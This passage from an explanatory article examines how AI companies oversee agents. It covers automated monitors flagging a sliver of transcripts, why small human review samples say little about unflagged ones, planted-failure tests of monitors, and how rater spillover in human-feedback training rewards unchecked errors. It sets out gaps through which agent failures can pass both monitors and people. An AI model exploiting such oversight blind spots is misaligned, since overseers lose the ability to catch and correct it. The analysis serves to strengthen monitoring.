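However, reviewers learn little about the other 99,950 flags from a week without serious findings. The filter may have removed the worst cases, particularly if it misses the same problems as the agents it monitors. Even if the 50 were chosen at random and all were harmless, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious cases would be 5.8%, or about 5,800 of that week's flags. Drawing 10 of the 50 at random from all the flags would be an easy improvement. If all of those were harmless for a year and conditions stayed the same, the bound would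 fall to about 0.6%.

A sample of flagged transcripts can't support any conclusion about the transcripts that the monitors didn't flag. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two in every thousand, out of an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform.

At this scale, people catch very few problems directly, and their reading matters mostly because it affects decisions. If a company reads 50 harmless transcripts, concludes that its agents are safe, and relaxes its automated monitoring, the loss could easily outweigh anything the readers found. If people check 50 of 100,000 transcripts at random, then under the detection rates used for the brief, a drop of 0.03 percentage points in the detection rate for the rest would cancel the direct benefit.

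Apollo has tested automated monitors at both companies by planting failures in records of agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the people who read what the monitors pass to them. They propose planting flaws across all agent activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the people.

### Ratings that train the next model

Developers also use human judgements of AI answers to train models. In a common method, people score or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted scores. If a rater checks one part of an answer and gives the unchecked parts too much credit, training rewards the model for errors in those parts.

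Spillover could weaken training by reducing what a model gains from improving the unchecked part of its answers as it gets better at the checked part. Suppose each answer contains a figure and a causal claim, and raters verify only the figure. In this invented example, they accept every correct causal claim. They reject a wrong one 40% of the time if the figure was wrong, because the error made them wary, but only 20% of the time if the figure was right. The reward for getting the causal claim right is the gap between how often raters accept correct and wrong claims. That gap averages 30 percentage points for a model that gets half its figures right, but only 21 points for one that gets 95% right.

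Collecting more ratings would not solve this, because random mistakes tend to cancel out but spillover pushes most raters in the same direction. There is already a lot of data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Many of those exchanges were open-ended conversations, so the figure is not a count of ratings.

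A developer could have one person rate the figure and another rate the causal claim, without seeing each other's scores. That would stop one rating from influencing the other, but neither rater would judge whether the figure supports the claim, so a third would have to look at the whole answer.

Rating platforms could also measure the spillover directly by showing a random half of the raters a verified result for the figure before they score the causal claim. The other half would score the same claim without it. If raters who see that the figure is correct are worse at rejecting wrong causal claims, the developer can estimate the size of the effect and give those ratings less weight in training.
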